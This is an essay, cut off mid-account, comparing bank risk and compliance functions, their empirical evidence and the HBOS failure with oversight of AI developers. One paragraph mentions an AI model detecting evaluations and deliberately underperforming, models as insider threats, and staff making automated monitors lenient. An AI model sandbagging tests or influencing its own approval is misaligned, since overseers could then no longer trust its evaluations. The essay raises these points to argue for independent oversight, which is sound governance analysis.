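# Keeping AI oversight independent: lessons from bank risk and compliance functions

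## How banks separate risk-takers from checkers, and the AI counterpart

A bank makes money by taking risks, such as lending to people who may not repay or buying securities that may fall in price. The employees who take these risks earn the bank's revenue and often a bonus for themselves, so the bank employs other staff to limit and check the risks. Most large banks divide their own employees into three lines, a structure known as the three lines model or, by its older name, the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who take the risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits for the first line, monitor it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board of directors on whether the first two lines work.

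Companies that develop advanced AI have a similar problem. They employ safety teams to test their models and run software that monitors the models in use. Both usually belong to the company that builds and sells the model. Banks have had decades to learn, often at great cost, whether checkers in that position can stay independent.

### One loan, three lines

Suppose a banker wants to lend £40 million to a property developer building a hotel. The duties in this example follow *Operational risk* (2026), the current guidance from the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors. The guidance covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, but banks divide the checking of loans and trades in much the same way.

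The lender is in the first line. She finds the borrower, negotiates the terms and writes the proposal. She is also the first person responsible for controlling the risk, because the Basel Committee expects business units to identify their own risks, put controls in place and report whatever the controls fail to catch. She has these duties even if the bank has a risk department.

Her proposal goes to a credit risk officer in the second line. The board has approved a limit of £50 million in lending to any one borrower. A limit is a ceiling on a measured risk, and passing it is meant to force the bank to act. The officer values the hotel himself instead of accepting the lender's figure, because the Basel Committee wants the second line to develop an independent view and keep evidence of its challenge. He also finds that two other companies the developer controls already owe the bank £20 million,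 so the new loan would bring the total to £60 million. The lender can shrink the loan to £30 million or ask for an exception, which is permission to exceed the limit. Neither she nor the officer has the authority to grant one, so he escalates the request to the chief risk officer (CRO), who heads the bank's risk function.

The officer is supposed to provide what supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to get a decision changed. A reviewer lacks influence if nobody has to answer their objections, even when the objections are excellent.

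Some months later, internal audit reviews a sample of property loans that includes this one. The auditors check whether the officer did his own valuation or copied the lender's, and whether the person who signed the exception had the authority to sign it. They don't judge whether the hotel loan was a good risk. They report to the board, not to the lender or the CRO. The Basel Committee's list of audit duties includes reviewing the second line's independence.

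The second line consists of risk managers and compliance officers. Risk managers assess how much the bank could lose and whether the board has agreed to bear that much. Compliance officers check whether the bank is breaking a rule. They might look at where the developer's money comes from, or whether the lender has an undisclosed stake in the hotel. The Basel Committee's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) defines compliance risk as the risk of legal or regulatory sanctions, material financial loss or loss of reputation from a failure to comply with laws, rules and codes of conduct. A loan can pass one check and fail the other. The two jobs still overlap enough that some banks put compliance inside the operational risk department, which the Committee accepts as long as the compliance staff stay independent.

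The second line is independent only in a limited sense. In larger banks, risk staff should report through a chain separate from the business units that generate the risk, while small banks may rely on separated duties and independent review. In the model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because supporting and challenging decisions is part of managing. Only internal audit has independence from management as a defining feature. The CRO may have a direct line to the board, which some financial regulators require, but is still an executive.

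### Where the model came from

Nobody is sure who invented the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that they came from the military, sport or quality control. It traces the first explicit use in print to 2003, probably in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or in an academic paper of the same year. The Basel Committee's 2005 compliance paper already contained most of the model's substance. It asked for a compliance function with formal status, a head, access to information and no conflicting duties, and for a separate audit function to review all of it.

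After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, regulators began to recommend the three lines of defense model by name. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2011) gave supervisors eleven principles to hold banks to and referred to the three lines throughout. According to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) adopted the model in a 2013 position paper that named operational management, the risk and compliance functions, and internal audit as the three lines. The IIA's 2020 revision dropped the word "defense", described the lines as roles rather than departments, and allowed companies to blend the first with the second.

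The IIA (2026) replaced that revision on 8 July 2026 with a statement written mainly for boards. The second line should still keep enough organisational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* by Mims (2026), a partner at an advisory firm. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the new definition of the second line (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) would fit the finance department, information security and much of senior management. He also thinks a risk function exists to help managers decide, and that "oversight" was always the wrong word for it. He has a point about the definition, because if almost any advisory team qualifies as a second line, a company can claim to have one without giving anybody the standing to object.

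Banks applied even the tighter definitions loosely. For the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions graded themselves on a 180-question questionnaire. Most reported full compliance with the three lines, but their written comments were less reassuring. A few had given business-line duties to the second line, and some had trouble showing that anyone had independently reviewed the first line's risk assessments. At some banks, operational risk staff helped review new products only by sitting on the approving committee, and the Basel Committee doubted that this was enough for effective challenge. Supervisors made no site visits to verify the answers, so actual practice was probably worse than reported.

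Banks also blur the lines when they put checkers inside the business unit and call them line "1.5" or "1B". *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, warns that such splits can dilute or fragment responsibility. However, embedded checkers hear about problems sooner. The Basel Committee allows the arrangement if the bank documents who does what and the compliance staff in the unit also report to the head of compliance.

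The model is still widely used. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said their organisation used it. Among those at financial institutions, the figure was 96%. He found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk.

### Why a firm wants checkers, and why it weakens them

It is in a bank's own interest to pay people to check its risk-takers, even when they get in the way of business. A loan officer who lends to a hotel collects her bonus this year, but the hotel may fail in five years, leaving the shareholders and the board to bear the loss and any fine. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on the executives for most of what they know, so they need someone inside the bank who will tell them what the executives would prefer to leave out.

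Banks are tempted to weaken their checkers because the business checkers turn away is easier to see than the losses they prevent. When the credit officer blocks the hotel loan, the bank immediately sees the lost fee and who was responsible for it, but nobody can prove that the loan would have gone bad. In a long boom, the officer seems to be turning away good business, and a rival bank is probably making the loan he refused.

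A firm that wants weaker oversight seldom abolishes its risk function, because just having one brings some benefit. Schuett suggests that an AI company adopting the three lines model might, as side benefits, get credit for responsibility with regulators and courts, hire risk managers more easily, and perhaps get cheaper finance. He doubts that most of these benefits amount to much, but a company would get all of them even if its second line existed largely on paper.

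The Basel definition of compliance risk also leaves a gap because it covers only harm to the bank. Harm to customers or the public counts when it leads to a fine, a loss or a scandal for the bank. Bank rules narrow this gap by penalizing banks for many harms to others. Schuett, who is concerned with harm to individuals and society, observes that risk teams at big technology companies mostly deal with business risks such as litigation and reputation. Such a team could do its job faithfully while nobody is responsible for a model's larger dangers.

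### Capture, incompetence and disagreement

Capture happens when checkers come to serve the interests or adopt the views of those they check, with or without bad intent. The term is easy to apply too widely, so it helps to return to the credit officer and suppose he approves the hotel loan on an inflated valuation.

When a bank's risk officer approves a loan on a half-built hotel that others think is too risky, there are several possible reasons. He may not know how to value the hotel, which is incompetence, and training or a better hire would fix it. He may know how, but after five years of sitting among the lenders and with hopes of joining them, he has come to see property the way they do. This is capture, though he may be sincere. Training won't help, and the bank would have to change where he sits, whom he answers to or his career prospects. Or he may have done the sums carefully and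 believe the valuation, and he would have approved the loan even if the lenders had opposed it. In that case he just disagrees with the people who think the loan is too risky, and there is nothing to fix, even if the hotel later goes bust.

Schuett cites a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto on the weaknesses of the three lines model, which treats two problems with the second line as distinct. The second line can be so close to the profit-seekers that it adopts their attitude to risk, or it can lack the skill to challenge anyone.

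A single approval will not show which of these problems is present, but a long run of decisions might. An officer who is merely bad at valuation should make mistakes in both directions, refusing some good loans and passing some bad ones, whereas a captured officer's mistakes tend to favour the business. The test is imperfect because an officer who cannot do the analysis will often borrow the lender's, and then his mistakes favour the business too. Limited information can have the same effect on a checker who is both able and unbiased. Schuett notes from earlier research on the model that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

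### The counterpart in an AI company

The first line at an AI developer is the teams that train models and ship products. Their equivalent of the hotel loan is a decision to train or release a model. The equivalent of the lending limit is a threshold in the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before training or release continues. The second line has the same two functions as at a bank. Risk management asks whether a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and compliance asks whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework.

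An oversight layer is any team or system in the company whose task is to check the model or the people building it. Some layers are teams, such as the staff who test models for dangerous capabilities. Others are automated monitors, which are models or classifiers that read another AI system's outputs or actions and flag or block some of them.

Schuett puts research leads and product managers in the first line, with responsibility rising to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line is the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer solely accountable for the risk management process. The third is internal audit, perhaps helped by an ethics board independent of management. In 2022, when he wrote, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the three lines model, and the laboratories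 usually had no internal audit team.

His most surprising advice is that companies should "arguably" avoid giving second-line work to their technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, which an outsider would see as the obvious choice. He accepts that these teams could do the work, but says they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That reason seems weak, since a company could change their job descriptions. A better reason is that safety researchers do a good deal of the building themselves. His own list of first-line tasks includes penetration testing and fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen data to make it safer, so a team with "safety" in its name may belong to the first line. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then measures how often it refuses is checking its own work, as the lender would be if she approved her own valuation.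 The IIA forbids this for internal auditors, who must decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible.

Independent experts whom the European Commission chose to lead the drafting of a code for AI developers have since written down a division of roles very close to Schuett's. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models. Under its Measure 8.1, a developer that signs the Code allocates four responsibilities for "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code presumes that a developer has met the measure if, as appropriate to the risks, it does the following:

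- It gives oversight to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- It gives ownership of the risk to executives who also run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- It gives support and monitoring to at least one other executive, for example a CRO, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
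- It gives assurance to someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function or its equivalent in support and outside auditors where appropriate.

The third item is the measure's strictest separation requirement, though small and medium-sized companies face a looser version. It keeps the monitoring executive out of the business but does not give that executive a veto over a release or protection against dismissal. It also includes "conducting risk assessments" among the monitoring duties, which is odd by banking standards. In the three lines model, the business assesses its own risk and the second line challenges the result, so in the 2014 review the Basel Committee criticised a small number of banks for leaving risk assessments mainly to control groups. An AI company may have good reason to depart from this, since the people who best understand dangerous capabilities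 may sit in the safety team, but someone else then has to challenge their assessment.

Measure 8.1 has only indirect legal force, because the Code is voluntary and the binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers may also try to prove compliance another way. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

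The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and access to models, require safeguards, ask a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it will first hold technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

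Schuett and the Code both assign these duties to people, so it is unclear where an automated monitor belongs. ICAEW's *Unpicking the Three Lines*, from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, notes that companies now often automate second-line compliance work and run it alongside the first line in real time. Which line such software belongs to depends on who sets its threshold, who may switch it off and who tests it. If the product team does all three for the classifier that screens its own chatbot, the classifier is a first-line control. If a separate risk team sets the threshold and the product team cannot change it, the classifier is doing second-line work, and an auditor still has to test whether it catches what it should.

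An AI monitor has no salary or career, so some of the usual ways of compromising a checker's independence don't work on it. But the developer still chooses the monitor's training data, the records it reads and the score at which it raises an alarm, so staff under pressure to ship can make it lenient without having to persuade anyone.

Unlike a loan, an AI model might try to influence whether it is approved. In the glossary to the European Commission's chapter, the definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and the definition of insider threats includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees. A developer therefore has to keep its monitors independent of both the model and the staff who want to release it.

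## Whether independent risk functions reduce risk: the statistical studies

If banks with strong risk departments lose less money than their rivals, the cause may be the departments, or it may be cautious managers, who tend both to avoid bad loans and to hire strong risk staff. In the second case, the staff may have changed nothing. Researchers have tried several ways of telling these explanations apart. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because some studied how much standing a bank's risk officers had, while others studied only whether the bank had appointed one.

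### Scoring the risk function at 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, began with the 100 largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They kept the 72 with publicly listed shares, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From each company's public filings for 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts a year by hand:

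- whether the bank had a CRO, or an equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
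- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's did that year

They combined the six into one number, the Risk Management Index, by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of the variation among banks as possible, so items that tend to rise and fall together get heavy weights. They therefore didn't have to decide whether a CRO's pay matters more than a committee's meetings. However, the weights reflect which features banks adopt together, which may not be the features that prevent losses.

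The pay item is less reliable than it looks. Listed companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in 20.5% of the yearly records. When the CRO was outside the top five, the authors assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth person on the list. When a bank had no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay if they could find it. They argue that these estimates make weak risk functions look stronger than they are, and so make a real effect harder to detect, which seems right.

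A bank has to take some risk to earn anything, so the study looked mainly at tail risk, the danger of very large losses. It measured this for each bank and year as the average fall in the bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days. The average across the whole sample was 4.7%.

The study first tested the index on the financial crisis, comparing each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, adjusted for size, capital, loans and earlier profits. An index one standard deviation higher, enough to move an average bank into roughly the top sixth, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk and a lower level of bad loans. JPMorgan scored 1.18 before the crisis and Citigroup 0.48, and a gap of that size was associated with bad loans lower by an estimated 1.3% or so of total assets. Return on assets was 89% higher for each standard deviation, in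 large part because bank profits were so small in those two years. The study warns against applying the crisis figures to normal times.

For the longer period from 1995 to 2010 they fitted an equation of this form:

*tail risk this year = constant + b × last year's index + adjustments for the bank's finances + a term for each year*

A negative *b* means that a stronger risk function in one year goes with smaller extreme losses in the next. The estimate was negative, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a 5.4% fall in tail risk. With a separate term for each bank, which compares the bank with itself at different times, the fall was 13.2%. That would reduce an average bad-day loss of 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but wouldn't save a bank already heading for collapse.

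Banks with a higher index had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but the study found no such link in other years. A chief executive who strengthened the risk function in 2004 could therefore not expect better share returns from it until the crisis came.

Some of the findings were fragile. In a 2010 version of the study, banks with strong risk functions held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or price. In the published version, the mortgage result loses statistical significance after adjustment for the biggest banks' especially large holdings, and the derivatives result no longer appears. So the evidence links strong risk functions to smaller losses, but it doesn't show which trades the risk officers prevented.

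It is also unclear which part of the index matters. The study also tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee as separate measures. In the crisis years, the committee measure accounted for most of the link with bad loans and tail risk, while higher relative pay for the CRO was associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time.

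The index also covers a narrow range of risks. Wells Fargo had the highest pre-crisis score of the 72 banks, yet regulators fined it in 2016 because employees had opened accounts that customers hadn't requested. A well-paid CRO and an active board committee may help limit lending losses but do little to prevent misconduct in the branches.

### Cautious banks choose strong checkers

The main objection to the study is that something else, such as the directors' dislike of risk, may explain both the strong risk function and the small losses. Directors who dislike risk will turn down dangerous business, and they will probably also give the CRO a high rank and a good salary. The bank will then have a strong risk function and small losses even if the CRO never changes a decision.

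Causation might also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks needs a strong risk function more. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses did have higher scores. This pattern would hide some of the benefit of risk management, since the strongest departments would be in the riskiest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 Russian financial crisis, which caused heavy losses at some US banks, to see which pattern was stronger. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next eleven years and improved them no more than other banks did. If banks matched their risk functions to their risks, the worst-hit banks should have improved theirs most. The result supports the sceptic's view that a bank has a lasting attitude to risk, which shapes both its trades and its risk department.

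The study addresses this in three ways. One is to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude that stays the same, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain the 13.2% figure. A change of attitude still could, for example if a new chief executive sold the riskiest assets and promoted the CRO in the same month. The fall in risk would then appear to come from the promotion.

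To account for changes in a bank's appetite for risk, the authors looked for something that would alter its risk function but not that appetite. They chose the average rise in the index from 1998 to 2000 among other banks of similar size. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk functions tended to have stronger ones later, and the authors argue that the peers' reforms could have affected a bank's losses a decade later only through its own risk function. Using only the part of the index predicted by the peers' reforms, they again found that a stronger risk function went with lower tail risk. But the result was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the assumption that the peers' reforms had no other effect on losses is open to doubt because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face the same rules.

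Their last method allowed for each bank's losses in the previous two years. By this estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in the index cuts average tail risk by more than half, which is hard to believe. They accept that both explanations probably apply and are very difficult to separate. Given their evidence, strong risk functions probably do some good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

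### Loans on either side of a threshold

A cleaner test compares two groups of loan applications that differ only in whether a risk manager checked them. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) found such groups among about 75,000 mortgage applications at a single European bank.

The process, as Berg describes it in a 2014 working-paper version, resembled the hotel loan on a smaller scale. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details, and the bank's software produced a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12. It also calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The loan officer alone could approve safe combinations of rating and percentage, while riskier ones needed a risk manager's consent. The software rejected the few applications rated 9 or worse.

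The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. The risk managers all worked in one city, never spoke to the borrowers and usually decided on a loan application within a day or two. They had the final say and accepted about 80% of the applications they saw.

From May 2009 the bank required a risk manager's approval for any loan worth 90% to 100% of the property's value if the applicant was rated 6, 7 or 8. Applicants rated 5 did not need this approval. Within two years, 2.54% of the loans rated 6 had defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5, even though a rating of 6 indicates a slightly higher risk of default.

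Comparing cases just either side of a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design. Berg fitted a trend in default rates on each side of the threshold and measured the jump between them. After allowing for worse ratings generally bringing more defaults, he estimated that a risk manager's involvement cut the default rate from 4.36% by about 2.8 percentage points, a reduction of well over half. Before May 2009, there was no threshold at that rating, and the default rate did not drop there.

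Berg also used the rule change to compare the kinds of loan that needed a risk manager only after May 2009 with loans whose treatment stayed the same. Default rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. Afterwards, the odds of default in the newly checked group fell by almost 60% relative to the other group. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate because it compares one group's change with another's.

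This is much stronger causal evidence than a comparison of banks. A cautious culture cannot explain the result, because every loan came from the same bank and a mechanical rule determined which ones a risk manager saw. Any other cause would have had to take effect at exactly the same rating and in the same month. Bank staff told Berg that they used the thresholds for nothing else, including pricing.

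Loan officers who feared a rejection could get around the rule by adjusting the applicant's details until the rating improved from 6 to 5. If they did this with their worst applicants, the unchecked group would contain more bad loans, and the risk managers would seem more effective than they were. The bank's system had kept the figures that officers first entered, so Berg could work out which loans should have gone to a risk manager. Using those original figures reduced the estimated fall in defaults only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

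A lower default rate doesn't show that checking helped the bank, because the checkers may also have turned away good customers. About 43% of unchecked applications became loans, against 28% of checked ones, so checking removed roughly a third of the loans. Suppose the default rate over two years would have been 5% without checking and was 2.5% with it. The missing third would then have had a default rate of about 10%, or 5% a year. The bank expected to recover around 70% of such a loan after a default, so it would have lost about 1.5% a year on these customers, more than the profit margin, which Berg puts at roughly 1%. Turning them away probably saved money, though not much per loan.

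Berg attributes the effect to the opposing incentives of the two jobs. In slides for a 2014 talk in Chicago, he compares risk managers with the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who knew no more than anyone else but had the task of arguing against proposed saints. Berg found that risk managers helped inexperienced loan officers no more than experienced ones, which is evidence against superior experience as the explanation. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, slides for the same event, the discussant DeYoung (2014) calls the results large and very robust but asks for a better explanation of them. The data don't fully settle whether risk managers caught bad loans or whether loan officers prepared better applications because they expected questions.

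The study covers one bank and a routine product. Many second-line staff have none of the three advantages that the bank's risk managers had: a veto, a clear rule about which cases they saw, and obvious evidence within two years if a borrower failed.

### When the law requires a risk officer

After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules made under it created something close to an experiment on whole banks. They required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Banks that had avoided these arrangements now had to adopt them, whatever their attitude to risk.

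*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. Risk, measured by swings in share prices, fell in both groups after the law passed, but it fell no further at banks that had to create a risk committee than at those that already complied. At banks that had to appoint a CRO, risk ended up higher than expected from the comparison group, by 23% of the typical level.

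That last result deserves little weight. Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, and the effect disappeared when the analysis excluded 2008 and 2009, when share prices had swung most at the banks that already had one. The committee finding is based on 14 banks, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a large benefit should have been visible and none appeared.

The two American studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer as a CRO if the role covered the whole company, and by that definition every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Banks then differed in the officer's rank and pay and in the board committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title and studied what happened when a bank appointed one. They offer as one possible explanation for their result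 that a bank can obey the law by appointing somebody whom the traders ignore. They also mention earlier work in which banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference.

### How a risk officer could add risk

Sociologists have gone further and argued that CROs made banks more dangerous. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) set out to explain why holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply at the many banks that had appointed CROs in response to regulators' policies to control risk-taking around the turn of the century.

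The study covered 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time. Banks with a CRO used more of the riskiest kinds of derivative: credit derivatives, and options and swaps arranged privately instead of on an exchange. They did not use more of the older, safer kinds, such as futures. A general expansion of trading would have raised both, so the difference suggests that something about the new officers encouraged the use of riskier contracts.

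Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is professional ambition. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the booming 1990s, when few executives worried about disaster. They won it back by promising to maximise risk-adjusted returns, or the most profit for a given amount of measured risk. A manager with that goal treats unused room below a limit as waste. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that CROs came to see derivatives as a way to raise risk to the allowed limit. This looks like capture in the sense used for the hotel loan, with a whole profession sincerely adopting the outlook of the people it checks before any particular bank had hired its members.

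The other mechanism is "organizational licensing". Once a bank has a senior risk officer, its trading desk managers may feel that someone else is handling risk and watch their own traders less closely. Berg cites supporting laboratory experiments by Falk and Kosfeld, in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled. Defaults fell at the mortgage bank Berg studied, so any such loss of care there must have been smaller than the benefit of the check.

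Reverse causation could also explain the derivatives study's results. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, and its holdings would then rise after the appointment even if the new officer restrained them. Canadian banks fit the theory poorly too. Many appointed CROs before the crisis but got into far less trouble, and Pernell says she does not yet know whether their CROs had different aims or their chief executives kept better control.

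Economists have given another reason an independent checker might fail. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, observed that many traders had in effect been selling insurance against rare events, collecting a steady premium and occasionally facing an enormous payout. Risk management was supposed to stop the bank from treating the whole premium as income and make it set aside enough capital for the payout. It failed to do this in the years before the crisis.

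A hypothetical example shows why a risk officer's job is hard. A trading desk collects £10 million a year for insuring against an event that has a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year and would cost £300 million. The expected cost is £15 million a year, so the bank loses £5 million a year on average. If the bank counts the premium as profit and pays the trader a tenth of it, she receives £1 million in most years and nothing in a year when the event happens. If a risk officer insists on setting aside £15 million a year, the desk records a loss and the trader gets no bonus, so she has a strong reason to oppose him.

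If she doubles the position, her bonus in a good year doubles to £2 million, while her worst outcome is still zero. Economists call such pay convex. The more danger the position poses to the bank, the more reason she has to fight the risk officer, whose salary doesn't change. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Landier and colleagues for the possibility that traders' pay is so convex that no risk officer can restrain them. In that case, even a CRO with a perfect reporting line could fail to restrain traders unless the bank also changed their pay. Berg's loan officers had a similar reason to push loans through, but they had little bargaining power once the software had sent an application to someone with a veto.

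### The case against the three lines

These findings bear on a wider dispute about the three lines model. Arndorfer and Minto, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, a body that supports bank supervisors, criticized all three lines. Banks rewarded first-line staff for profit when profit and safety conflicted, and internal audit was limited by what individual auditors knew. They proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line.

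Howard Davies, a former chairman of the UK's Financial Services Authority, and Maria Zhivitskaya discussed a different complaint in a 2018 article on the model. When several groups are in charge of a risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it, so the bank seems safer than it is. This resembles the licensing effect that Pernell and colleagues describe, so their derivatives study gives the complaint some support. Other critics object to the cost and delay of so many layers.

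Defenders of the model reply that these faults lie in how banks have applied it, and that banks can correct them without giving up the separation of duties. Schuett takes this view and notes that the model has improved over the years. The reply is partly reasonable, since letting loan officers approve every loan themselves would not make a mortgage bank safer. But it also makes the model hard to test, because defenders can blame any failure on poor application. Berg's study supports one component, a second line that can veto individual cases. None of these studies measures what the third line adds.

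Critics can also infer too much from losses. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, distinguishes mistakes by risk managers from risks that were reasonable to take at the time but turned out badly. If a CRO correctly reports a one-in-fifty chance of a large loss and the board accepts that risk, the risk function has done its job even if the loss occurs. Success can also mislead, because a bank with very poor risk managers can get through a calm decade.

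### What an AI company cannot count

All of these studies depend on a long record of failures. Berg could count defaults because a default was clearly defined as a loan 90 days behind, and thousands of people had borrowed under the same rules. Ellul and Yerramilli had about a thousand yearly records and a crisis that exposed the weak banks at the same time. AI companies have had few severe failures, and there is no agreed measure of failure equivalent to a loan default.

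By the usual statistical standards, showing that review halves a 5% failure rate takes about 900 cases on each side of the threshold. If failures happen once in 10,000 cases, it takes about 470,000 on each side. No AI company makes nearly that many decisions to release a model. Comparing companies would be no easier, because the number that build the most advanced models is closer to the handful of banks in the Dodd-Frank study than to the 72 in Ellul and Yerramilli's.

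AI companies do see many small failures, so a developer could copy Berg's design for minor product changes. It would give each change a risk score, send those above a threshold to the second line, and leave those just below it with the product team. After a few months, it could compare how often each group led to complaints or broke the company's own rules. It would need to keep the first score the product team entered, for the same reason Berg needed the loan officers' first figures.

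Such a test would take few resources and would probably teach the company something about its reviewers. It would not show whether they could stop a rare disaster, when the pressure to proceed is greater and nobody on either side has seen a similar case. The evidence from banks has the same gap. Berg's mortgage data cannot show whether those risk managers could have restrained a trading desk that was earning half the bank's profits.

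## Who appoints and can dismiss the head of control

The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study had the final say on each loan the software sent them. On bigger questions, such as whether a whole division is lending too much, the second line depends on its head, who may have to oppose the bank's most profitable executives. The chief executive often appoints that person and can also dismiss them. The failure of the British bank HBOS shows how much this power can damage a risk department that reviewers had approved.

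### Three risk directors in three years

HBOS, formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland in 2001, failed in October 2008 and needed a large amount of public money. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that took over from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), describes it as a simple bank that still created a big problem. It took too much risk in lending to companies and property developers, expanded overseas without regard to the dangers, and relied on funding that dried up in the crisis.

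The bank's three lines of defence were sound on paper. The accounting firm PwC reviewed them in 2004 and found that they generally worked well, which helped persuade the FSA to remove an extra capital requirement that December. But PwC said the structure would work only if the central risk department challenged the divisions rigorously and had "teeth".

The condition mattered because the risk staff inside each division were not independent. HBOS counted them as part of the first line and tied their pay to their division's results, and they became too close to its targets. Independent checking therefore depended on the central department, Group Risk. Its head, the group risk director, did the job of a CRO and reported to the chief executive, James Crosby.

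HBOS created that post in January 2005 and gave it to Jo Dawson, whose background was in sales. The bank had earlier hired a headhunter to look for outside candidates. The FCA and PRA found evidence that, once the FSA had accepted PwC's favourable review of the risk department, senior managers chose an internal appointment because it would cost much less.

The FSA, which had to approve the appointment, had doubts about it, partly because Dawson would oversee a sales business she used to be responsible for. Crosby answered that she had every incentive to do well, since she could use the job as a "launch pad for a more senior role". HBOS's company secretary passed on Crosby's view that the FSA should not second-guess his decision. Neither Dawson nor the two directors who followed her were risk specialists. Dawson moved to a more senior role after about a year, and her immediate successor stayed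 18 months.

There is a reasonable case for appointing someone like Dawson. A successful manager may carry more weight with the heads of divisions than a career risk officer would, and can leave the technical work to specialists. KPMG, the bank's auditor, made this second point when it looked into the appointment in 2005, and the FCA and PRA accepted that the FSA's approval was justifiable at the time. But by the end of 2005 HBOS had lost its three most senior and qualified risk staff. Dawson maintained that she still had a strong team, which included a former partner from a large consultancy.

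Group Risk could influence the divisions, but Dawson told a parliamentary inquiry that it had no right to veto any decision. It checked lending by sampling loans the divisions had already approved, and tested only whether the divisions had followed the process. When corporate lending reached the limit for an industry, the responsible committees typically raised it. The third director, Hickman, said Group Risk was much better at challenging the retail bank than the corporate division, where much of the dangerous lending took place.

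In late 2008, staff in Group Risk and the divisions thought the corporate division was setting aside too little money for bad loans. They had difficulty persuading senior management, including the group risk director, who headed the second line.

The FCA and PRA concluded that the rapid turnover and lack of specialists "inevitably weakened" Group Risk's influence. The investigators already knew that the bank had failed when they made this judgement, but the events of 2008 support it. But a veteran risk director might also have failed under the same chief executive and without a veto.

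### The removal of Paul Moore

Paul Moore, one of the specialists who left, ran group regulatory risk throughout 2004, a job much like head of compliance. On 25 October that year, HBOS told the FSA in confidence that it planned to make Dawson group risk director, with Moore reporting to her. Moore says he learned on 8 November that he was redundant. Two days later, Crosby told the FSA that Moore had agreed to leave.

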